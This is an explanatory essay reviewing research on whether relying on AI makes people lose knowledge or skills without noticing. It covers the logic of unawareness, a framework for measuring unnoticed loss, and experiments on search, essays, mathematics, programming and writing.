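# Does relying on AI leave people unaware of what they no longer know?

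## What does it mean to lose knowledge without noticing?

Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work a task takes. The review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) opens with the everyday example of setting a phone reminder for an appointment. AI systems let people offload much bigger jobs, such as finding material on a question, reading it, weighing it and writing up an answer. Someone who hands over such a job often finishes sooner, but they may end up knowing less than if they had done it themselves, and they may not realise this.

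The worry, which Plato had about writing, is that people lose their own knowledge or skill and cannot tell that they have. Testing them without the AI gives evidence about the loss but does not settle whether they are aware of it, because a person who has forgotten how to do something may know that they have forgotten.

Suppose a town councillor has to vote on a lower speed limit and asks an AI system for a briefing on whether such limits reduce accidents. She gets two clear, accurate pages and bases her vote on them. If she had spent an evening searching for herself, she would have opened a long report that turned out to be about motorways, then found two studies that disagreed and tried to work out why. She might also have come across a question she had not thought of, such as what happens to traffic on neighbouring streets. Little of this would have gone into her notes, but she would have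 remembered some of it. Having read only the briefing, she does not know that she missed any of this.

Researchers have measured some of what readers of AI search answers are not shown. Smith (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that Google placed an AI-written summary above its ordinary results for 51.5% of representative user queries, and that the summaries' sources overlapped little with those results. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, ran 11,000 real queries through several systems. A page of ordinary Google results offered nine or ten links, while the model GPT-4o-mini, with web search turned on, cited a median of three sources. With search on, the model also used hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" 40% less often than without it. GPT-4o-mini is now old and small, so the exact figures will have changed. Huang and colleagues also cite a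 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

The pages that people skip often differ from one another. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators judged that 297 of 458 queries (65%) returned results that a reader would have to reconcile or piece together. Only five cases involved outright misinformation. Everyday searches may well return fewer real disagreements, because the researchers assembled these queries to study conflicting sources and counted results that merely complemented each other.

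None of this shows that the councillor would have learned more by searching. Plenty of people read the first link and stop.

Knowledge can also be lost unnoticed when one colleague hands work to another. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes an invented patient who comes to hospital with chest pain and returns 38 hours later, feeling worse. The doctors' working diagnosis had been muscular pain. They had used a scan to rule out a clot in the lung, but had set aside pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, without excluding it. Greengrass warns that an AI-written handover summary can present the working diagnosis as settled. The next doctor would then have no sign that another diagnosis was still possible.

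### Lost skills, missing skills and wrong ones

The councillor missed information, but people can also lose skills or fail to gain them. Writers on medical training describe three ways this happens. Deskilling means getting worse at something one could already do, as when a doctor who once read heart traces well lets an AI read them for years and then struggles to read them alone. Never-skilling means not acquiring a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it, which may happen to a trainee who has seen the AI's reading since her first day. Mis-skilling means learning the AI's errors, so that the trainee later makes the same mistakes by herself. The terms apply to particular skills, not to basic abilities such as memory span.

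Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI as Teammate* that deskilling is easier to spot than never-skilling or mis-skilling, because the person does worse on a test they used to pass. Never-skilling produces no such drop, and mis-skilling "presents itself as learning". They offer this ranking as conjecture and note that nobody has yet produced direct evidence of never-skilling in medical trainees. Still, their point about never-skilling seems right, because a person who never had a skill has no earlier performance to compare with.

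A single test without AI also cannot show whether a skill has faded or never formed. Greengrass predicts that retraining would show the difference, since people tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

Whether people notice that they have lost knowledge depends on metacognition, the monitoring and regulating of their own thinking. Monitoring includes feeling unsure, and regulating includes acting on that feeling, such as by checking a result or continuing to search. Greengrass points out that doctors can hand this work over to AI too, by no longer judging for themselves whether its answer is good enough for the case at hand.

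Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of their performance matches their actual performance. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, uses the standard example of a well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements and is right about 70% of the time. On a test, someone who expects five right answers and gets five is well calibrated about that test.

### Known and unknown gaps

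Most people who do not know a friend's phone number know that they don't, so they look it up and the gap does little harm. Someone who is unaware of a gap is not prompted to look up what is missing. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) describe a man having a house built who fails to foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. They write that it would be absurd to say that he knows that he doesn't know about the rule.

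In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, a person is unaware of p when they do not know p and do not know that they do not know it. If k stands for "the person knows that", this is written ¬kp ∧ ¬k¬kp. Modica and Rustichini introduced this definition in an earlier paper. Their *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (1999) compares unawareness with two more familiar conditions, such as being certain whether it is raining and being consciously uncertain about it. A person who is unaware does not have the matter in mind at all.

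Unawareness conflicts with negative introspection, the principle that a person who does not know something knows that they do not know it (¬kp → k¬kp). The man with the driveway is a counterexample, because he does not know something and does not know that he does not know it. Economists' standard models of information include this principle. In those models, a person knows every possible state of the world and is unsure only which one is true, so they can always tell what they do not know.

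Giving up the principle is not enough to model unawareness well. Dekel and colleagues proved that in standard models, where a fact is a set of possible states of the world, a few modest assumptions imply that nobody is unaware of anything. Variants of the theorem allow unawareness, but only in someone who knows nothing at all.

Suppose the man is unaware of the driveway rule. Dekel and colleagues assume that he is then unaware of his unawareness, and it follows that he does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of the rule. They also assume that nobody can know that they are unaware of a specific fact, since knowing this would bring the fact to mind. So "he does not know that he is unaware of the rule" is true in every state of the model. Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so the man must know this statement. This contradicts the earlier conclusion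 that he does not know it.

The philosophers Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but reject the conclusion that standard models rule out unawareness. The theorem requires the assumptions to hold in every state, including states included only to represent what somebody considers possible. Fritz and Lederman use a three-state example to show that the contradiction disappears if the assumptions need to hold only in states that stand for real situations. They also distinguish several meanings of "aware", including attending to something and having the concepts to think of it. The councillor has every concept she needs to think about traffic on the neighbouring streets, but she isn't attending to it. Her case fits a 2009 model, which Schipper (2014) credits to Li in *Unawareness*, that treats awareness as the set of questions a person has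 in mind. An evening of searching might have given her new questions as well as answers.

In a footnote, Dekel and colleagues write that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. Had somebody asked her what AIDS was, she would surely have known that she did not know. The question alone would have made her aware of the gap. Similarly, asking people whether AI has weakened their skills may raise a possibility they had not considered. Someone who then considers it and wrongly answers "no" is misjudging the possibility rather than overlooking it. They still do not know that they do not know, so for most practical purposes they are as badly placed as before. This means surveys will mostly detect misjudgement, and researchers may learn little from them about how often people consider the possibility unprompted.

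People can also know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* sets out to formalise this state of mind. The councillor may well have a healthy suspicion that her two pages left things out, but she would still not know where to look for them.

### Measuring an unnoticed loss

Measuring how much knowledge someone has lost, and how much of that loss they have noticed, requires four numbers. A ten-question test can illustrate them.

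- U is unaided performance: how many questions the person gets right once the AI is taken away.
- C is counterfactual ability: how many they would get right unaided had they never used the AI for this work.
- P is the person's own estimate of U.
- Q is the person's own estimate of C.

The loss is C − U. The overestimate, P − U, is how far people overrate what they can do now. The felt loss, Q − P, is the drop they believe they have suffered. The unnoticed loss is the loss minus the felt loss, or (C − U) − (Q − P).

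U is the easiest to measure, since a researcher can remove the AI and set the test. Nobody can observe C directly, because it is the score the person would have got if they had never used the AI. Their score before they started can't stand in for it, since a learner would have improved in the meantime. Researchers usually estimate C from a control group. Koch cites a field experiment with 994 students by Bastani and colleagues, in which those who had practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% below the control group when they worked without it. Such a figure is an average, and a mean loss of two questions could mean that everybody lost two, or that half the group lost four and the rest lost none.

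This comparison is needed even for something as simple as a shopping list. The review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory alone. The performance of the memory-only group gives the estimate of C.

P is a person's answer to "How many would you get right today without the AI?" and Q is their answer to "How many would you get right today if you had never used it?" Both questions require people to imagine working in a way they may have given up, and there is some reason to doubt that they do this well. According to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people misjudge how hard simple tasks would be without AI. That mistake is about effort rather than ability, but it comes from a similar act of imagination.

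Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, would both have scored 7 out of 10 without AI but now score 5. Each has lost 2 points.

Anna thinks she would score 7 today (P = 7) and would also have scored 7 if she had never used the AI (Q = 7). She overrates herself by 2. Because she thinks the two scores are the same, she doesn't notice any of the 2 points she has lost. If she takes the test and sees her mark, it will be lower than she expected.

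Ben correctly thinks he would score 5 today (P = 5), but he also thinks he would have scored 5 without the AI (Q = 5). His overestimate is zero, so a test of his present ability won't surprise him. Because he thinks he would have done no better without the AI, he too is unaware of his entire loss.

| | C | U | P | Q | Loss | Overestimate | Felt loss | Unnoticed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
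| Anna | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clara | 7 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Good calibration therefore does not prove that a person is aware of a loss, because calibration compares P with U, and Ben's mistake is in Q. Never-skilling seems especially likely to produce people like Ben, since a trainee who never had the skill has no memory of being better. Koch's scheme, the closest published one to this, tracks a person's output, understanding, calibration and self-assessed ability, but not what the person would otherwise have been able to do, so it would find no problem in Ben's case.

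Bad calibration does not prove unawareness either. Rearranging the formula gives the unnoticed loss as (P − U) − (Q − C), the person's error about their present ability minus their error about their counterfactual ability. If the two errors are equal, they cancel. Clara, in the last row of the table, overestimates both abilities by three questions, yet she knows that relying on AI has lowered her score by two questions. A study that finds AI users overconfident therefore does not show that they are unaware of a loss, since they might be just as overconfident about how they would have turned out without AI.

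The unnoticed loss can also be negative. For example, someone might still score 7, the same as they would have without the AI, but expect a 5 after reading a lot about deskilling. They think they have lost 2 points when they have lost none.

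## What do people learn when AI gathers the information?

If the councillor had searched for herself, she would have done several jobs that the AI did for her. She would have turned a vague question about speed limits into search terms and tried others when the first results were useless. She would have guessed from titles which pages to open, weighed the two conflicting studies, and formed a view she could put in a few sentences. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* says that ordinary search takes more time and effort but gives learners chances to meet varied information and compare sources before they judge.

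### Why the work of searching might matter

Memory research gives some reason to think that people learn from summarizing information themselves. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf showed people pairs of words such as "rapid" and "fast". Sometimes people read both words, and sometimes they saw only "rapid" and the letter f and had to supply a word with the same meaning. They later remembered the words they had supplied better than the words they had only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who writes her own summary of five web pages gets this benefit, which she would miss if she read an AI's summary instead.

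The older theory of levels of processing makes the broader claim that memories last longer when people think about what something means and relate it to what they already know. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* points out that an AI answer arrives with that thinking already done. Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to search in *Easy Come, Easy Go?* They argue that people learn most from searching when it makes them actively take information in, and that chatbots are faster but make people do less of this.

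A desirable difficulty is something that makes learning slower or harder at the time but improves what people remember later. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term in the 1990s. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. The students who reread it remembered more than the others after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). An immediate test can therefore favour the easier method even when people remember less from it in the long run.

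Some difficulties in gathering information don't help people learn. The councillor would have spent ten minutes on the report on motorways and learned little about side streets, so she is no worse off for missing it.

An AI summary removes most of the need to choose and compare sources. People still have to ask a question, but a loosely worded one usually gets a decent answer, so they have less reason to work out what they want to know. The summary may still include contradictions, but usually with a judgment about which claim is right. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, adds taking notes and deciding what matters to the steps that AI makes unnecessary.

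Someone who gets an answer from AI can still work through the material herself, by asking the AI why studies disagree or by closing the window and writing her own summary. The memory research predicts a loss for people who read the answer and stop, but it predicts much less about people who use the AI as a tutor.

### Advice written after AI and after web search

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested the prediction in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of the experiments, people used either web search or a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to learn about an everyday topic, then wrote advice about it.

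In the first experiment described in Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026), 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. One group read up on the subject with Google and the other with ChatGPT. Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, and then put less thought and time into their advice. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person. It also mentioned fewer concrete facts, according to New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025).

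infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 independent evaluators found the advice written after AI use less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The evaluators did not know how the writers had learned about the topic.

The second experiment, with 1,979 participants, controlled for the possibility that ChatGPT and Google gave people different information. Each person typed a single query, and everyone then received the same content, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still did worse. The third experiment changed the topic to leading a healthier life. Both groups used Google, but one saw ordinary results and the other saw Google's AI summary. The group that saw the summary again did worse.

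Adding live web links to the AI's summaries did not remove the effect either. Melumad explains in a ScienceAlert essay that people who already had a summary felt little motivation to open the sources. This fits Pew's finding that users hardly ever click the sources in Google's AI summaries.

These experiments are better evidence about the advice people write than about what they know. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that the researchers judged depth using participants' own reports, human judges and text-analysis software. Someone who has learned a lot about tomatoes may still write only three lines to an imaginary friend, especially if, as Hedrih notes, the pay does not depend on the quality of the advice. AI users felt less invested in what they wrote, so part of the shortfall could come from putting less effort into writing. Later experiments found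 the same thing with topics that mattered to participants personally. This addresses the concern about the imaginary friend, but it does not show how much of the shortfall came from knowing less and how much from trying less.

The participants' own reports count against the idea that such losses are invisible. People who had used AI reported learning fewer new things and feeling less ownership of their advice. New Mexico State University reports that people felt they had learned less from the summary even when the facts were identical.

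Still, no participant compared ChatGPT with Google. Someone who used ChatGPT and says "I didn't learn much about gardening" may think there wasn't much to learn. To find out whether she had noticed a loss, the researchers needed to ask how much she thought she would have learned from Google, which is Q in the previous section. The difference between the two groups' average ratings doesn't measure that.

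People may also have been judging their learning by their effort. If both groups absorbed the same facts equally well, the group that did less work was wrong to feel it had learned less. The opposite mistake happens too, so only a knowledge test can show whether people are underestimating or overestimating what they learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but scored lower on a knowledge test than students who used traditional study methods.

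### A trial in which students with AI learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave such tests in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, and their results favour AI. They recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States and randomly assigned each an unfamiliar topic: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Each student received a short introductory text and had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. In half the computer labs, students could use AI, and a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o was already open on each screen. In the other half, they could use Google and other ordinary sources but not AI.

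All the students then took a five-question test without help. Those who had not been given AI access got 56.3% right, and access raised scores by 6.7 percentage points. That is 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Only about two-thirds of the students who could use AI did so. For those who did, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of 0.40 standard deviations.

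A week later, the students took an unannounced test of ten new questions, again unaided. Those who had had access to AI still scored 5.1 points higher, or about half a question, and the gap was again 0.27 standard deviations. So the immediate gain lasted the week, unlike the gain from rereading, which is large at first but disappears within days.

The gain may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because students in the AI labs were more likely to cheat on the first test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could account for up to a third of the immediate difference. Cheating is less likely to explain the gap a week later, when students faced new questions.

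The students also wrote their second essays unaided. Those who had access to AI the week before wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. This result is less settled than the test scores. The paper's earlier version, from March 2026, reported that graders preferred the AI group's first essays. The July version finds little difference in the first essays and an improvement only in the second. Both versions report almost the same gain on the tests.

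#### Explaining against writing

Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to sort the students' ChatGPT conversations by what the AI did. About half of the AI users worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and about a third had it do the work, typically by drafting their essay. The table gives each group's lead over the students without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, unaided |
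|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI explained | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| AI did the work | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The students who let the AI write initially handed in much better essays, but that advantage had disappeared completely a week later. Anyone grading only the first essay would have wrongly concluded that these students had learned more.

The comparison has weaknesses. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to begin with. Only about 70 students used AI, and neither group's lead a week later is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The students who let AI do the work gained less, or perhaps nothing, but there is no sign that they lost anything, since they did not score below the students who had no AI.

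#### Did the students know?

Right after the learning phase, students rated their knowledge from 0 ("I know nothing about this topic") to 10 ("I am an expert"). The two groups' ratings were nearly identical, although the AI group later scored higher on the test. The AI group may not have realized that they had learned more, or the scale may be too coarse to register a difference of a third of a question.

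Contractor and Reyes came much closer to measuring what is needed after the second test, when they asked students to estimate how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. For the students who had AI, these estimates are P and Q. On average, they put their own score at 37.2%, far below the true average of 51% across all students. But they thought AI had raised their score by 3.8 points, close to the measured gain of 5.1. Like Clara in the previous section, they misjudged both scores by a similar amount, so the errors nearly cancelled in the difference. Students without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.2 points, about five times the real effect.

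This is one of the few direct measurements of whether people know how AI affected their learning, and the students judged it well. The subgroups that gained the most also believed they had gained the most, so the match does not seem to be just an accident of averaging. But both groups expected AI to help them, and in this setting it did. Students with the same expectation would be wrong in a setting where AI lowers their scores, and this experiment cannot show whether they would find out.

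### Worse recall after weeks, and after minutes

*ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a loss, unlike Contractor and Reyes, who found a gain. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the traditional group 68.5%.

There is little evidence for the interpretation that AI's benefits fade and its costs emerge with time, as with rereading. Contractor and Reyes mention two other experiments that measured retention, one a day later with cover letters and one a week later with computer code, and both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations. Barcaui's delay was much longer, but his students, task and way of using AI were also different. Seeing a gain turn into a loss would require following one group of learners from the first day to the 45th, which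 nobody has done.

The most famous study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), is also one of the weakest. In it, 54 people wrote short essays over three sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

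In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain activity stayed lower. The researchers call this "cognitive debt", meaning a harm from earlier AI use that appears later.

In a published comment on the paper, Stankovic and colleagues criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. They also say that too little information is available for others to reproduce the analysis. The small sample matters most for the fourth session, because the claim about debt depends on 18 people, whom the swap divided into two smaller groups. Weaker connectivity is also hard to interpret, because it may mean only that people were doing less at that moment, which nobody disputes.

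The quoting result is simpler and the gap is very large, so it is probably real. But it measures people's memory of their own essays. Someone who pastes in a paragraph has barely read it, so we can't judge how much she knows about the topic from her failure to quote it. In interviews, the ChatGPT group reported low ownership of their essays, the search group a strong sense of ownership and the unaided group the strongest. Melumad and Yun's participants reported much the same. People seem fairly good at sensing that a text is not really theirs, though this is easier than sensing what they would have learned by writing it.

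### Why the results differ

Reviews of the wider literature mostly find that AI helps people learn. *The calculator analogy* describes four large meta-analyses from 2025, all of which found generally positive effects on learning. But results vary widely between trials. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of AI learning aids, with 955 students, and found an average gain in knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations. Its prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new trial would probably fall, ran from −0.81 to 1.88, which includes both serious harm and very large benefit.

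The studies disagree partly because AI replaced different things in each. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, an AI summary replaced the search. At Middlebury, students with AI also had a set text, Wikipedia and the rest of the web. They spent a larger share of their time reading and searching than students without AI, and less of it writing. The trial is therefore less a test of letting AI gather information than of letting it do some of the drafting and answer questions about the reading. Its result is still a problem for a simple version of the generation argument, which would predict that students who write less of their own essay learn less.

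The time people spend matters at least as much. Melumad and Yun's participants could stop when they liked, and those with AI stopped sooner. The Middlebury students had little else to do in the lab, and both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task.

Whether students learn more with AI could depend on how long they work. Students without AI scored 30.6% right before the session and 56.3% after it, a gain of 25.7 points. Students with AI gained 32.4 points. By a rough calculation, if knowledge grew steadily through the session, the AI group would have reached the other group's final score after about 26 minutes. Learning probably slows as a session goes on, so they would have reached it sooner. But a student who used AI to finish in ten minutes would very likely have ended up knowing less than one who worked for the full time without it. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that AI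 will raise learning overall, because outside a lab many students use it to save time.

The measures also differ, because people can do well on a multiple-choice test by having come across many facts, but to give good advice they have to connect those facts. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) found this split in one experiment. People who took their own notes drew more connections between concepts in a later piece of writing, while people whose search was steered with AI named more concepts. The note-takers were more certain of their understanding, and the AI group thought they knew more. If that pattern is general, AI users could outscore searchers on a quiz and still write thinner advice, and each group would be partly right about its own knowledge.

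In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) found that learners had more nuanced exchanges with a chatbot than with a search engine, but their learning outcomes were not broadly better. The study had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a small or moderate difference.

When Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI affects learning in college, the most common point in their answers was that it depends on how one uses it. Their comparison of using AI for explanations and using it for writing supports this only weakly, because the students chose for themselves how to use it. The 13 other randomised experiments they collected support it more strongly. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, as with the plain GPT-4 tutor that Bastani and colleagues tested, and the gains often came where it acted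 as a coach. In one of these experiments, by Hou and colleagues, students who received guidance on studying with AI did better than students who only had access to it.

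## Do skills weaken when AI does the reasoning?

The tests at Middlebury mostly measured what students knew about a topic. Solving an equation or finding a bug in a program is a skill, and people learn skills mainly by practising them. When AI does the reasoning, people practise less, so they may never learn a skill (never-skilling) or may lose one they had (deskilling). Researchers can test for never-skilling in an afternoon, but deskilling may take months or years to appear, and there is much less evidence for it.

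Almost everyone does worse after losing a useful tool, so a drop in performance does not by itself show a loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, mention a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants with no technical background did better at data science with AI but lost the advantage without it. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, and a person who takes off an exoskeleton is no weaker than before putting it on. Researchers can detect a loss of skill only by comparing people who used the AI with similar people who never had it.

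### Mathematics with a chatbot

Bastani and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, then students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. During practice, one group had only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with hidden instructions from teachers. The instructions included correct solutions, common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

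Students who practised with GPT Base got marks 48% higher in practice than students who had only books, and those who used GPT Tutor got marks 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the books-only group. These are relative differences. The books-only group got about 32% of the exam marks, and the GPT Base group got about 5 points less.

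The chat logs suggest that most students asked GPT Base for the answer and copied it, so they had hardly practised when the exam came. Mis-skilling, in which students learn the chatbot's mistakes, is also possible, since Dolan (2026) notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. But the results don't fit that explanation well. Each exam problem had a close counterpart in the practice set, and students did not do measurably worse on the problems where the chatbot's reasoning had most often gone wrong.

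The students don't seem to have noticed. The GPT Base group had lost 5 points, but Dolan reports that they felt they had learned as much as their classmates. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although their exam marks only matched the control group's. The students gave these opinions just after the exam, presumably before seeing a mark, so struggling with the problems was not enough to alert them. The ratings don't directly measure whether students felt a loss, but the GPT Base group's ratings are what one would expect if few of them had noticed.

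The experiment covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still a novelty, and students took the exam straight after practicing. They clearly learned less from those sessions, but the experiment does not show whether they would have caught up by the end of the year.

### Learning to program

Shen and Tamkin ran their experiment at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 adults who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

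The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, possibly because the programmers without AI had more practice at it. In the screen recordings, a typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had caused them, while a typical AI user ran into one.

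After watching the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
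| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. People in the bottom row spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least, so extra time did not help when the AI did the thinking. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

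These results don't show that asking for explanations prevents AI use from reducing learning, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. If the better programmers were the ones who asked questions, they should be compared with the better half of the control group, who must have scored above 67%. In that case, even the users who asked questions may have learned less than they would have without AI.

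On a seven-point scale, the AI group rated their own learning lower than the control group did. Nine of them left comments, and by a generous count five regretted how little they had learned. One felt they had become "lazy" and had read the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Another reported "a lot of gaps in my understanding", and a third was surprised to have learned nothing about one of the library's basic functions.

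However, the programmers filled in the survey after the quiz, so they had just spent up to 25 minutes failing to answer questions about Trio. Someone who had pasted in working code and not taken a quiz might have judged their learning differently. But the Turkish students had also just taken a test, and they did not report learning less. Perhaps experienced programmers remember how it felt to learn other libraries properly, while students new to combinatorics have less to compare with.

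Most of the junior developers interviewed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) also said, without a quiz to prompt them, that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. One said it sometimes felt as if "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because the AI had already told them. They still asked about business rules and the design of the whole system. Being asked about learning may have prompted some of these answers, but the developers could at least say what they were giving up.

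### Giving up after ten minutes

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people scored lower on their own after only about ten minutes of using AI. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, and could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and they did not lose money for skipping or answering wrongly.

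The second experiment repeated this with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The table shows what people did on the three final problems.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
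| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so many of the weakest people were dropped from the group without AI but kept in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

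Ten minutes with a chatbot probably didn't make adults forget fractions. Part of the gap must come from practice, because the people without AI had just done a dozen similar problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Another part comes from people who had used AI giving up and skipping more problems. Even if they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, this would explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. At least about half therefore comes from problems they tried and got wrong.

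The people who did worse after using the AI were mainly those who had used it to get answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly done this, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But the 12% who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, well above the control group. Not using the AI can't have taught them fractions, so they must have been better at fractions or more determined to begin with. Self-selection probably also explains some of the low score among those who asked for answers.

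Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They also suggest that people who rarely work alone never find out what they are capable of, though their experiments did not test this. If this is right, AI use would weaken performance and also remove the experience people use to judge it.

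### When practice with AI works better

In Lira, Rogers and colleagues' *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised with AI became better at writing without it. The researchers gave 2,238 people a short lesson in five principles of clear professional writing, such as "less is more". One group then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter alone, another practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the principles, and a third did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

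People who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, and said they put in less effort. Yet the letters they wrote without AI were better by 0.38 standard deviations, and by 0.41 a day later. Independent readers, who did not know how anyone had practised, also slightly preferred the AI group's letters when choosing whom to interview.

A further experiment, with 2,003 people, found that practice wasn't necessary. People who only looked at an AI-written example improved as much as those who used the tool. They also learned more than people who wrote their own text, which the generation effect alone would not predict. The likely reason is that people can see what makes a cover letter good by reading it. By contrast, Lira and colleagues point out, the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem often doesn't show how anyone reached it.

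They also compared the tool with 49 professional editors, who had 25 years of experience on average. People who had practised with the tool scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those who had received an editor's comments and revisions. This is weaker evidence against editors than it seems, because GPT-4o scored the letters on how closely they followed the five principles, which the tool was built to apply. Human readers were equally willing to interview people from both groups.

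People who had practised with AI learned more than those who had practised alone, but reported learning about the same amount. They did not overestimate how much they had learned, and may have underestimated it.

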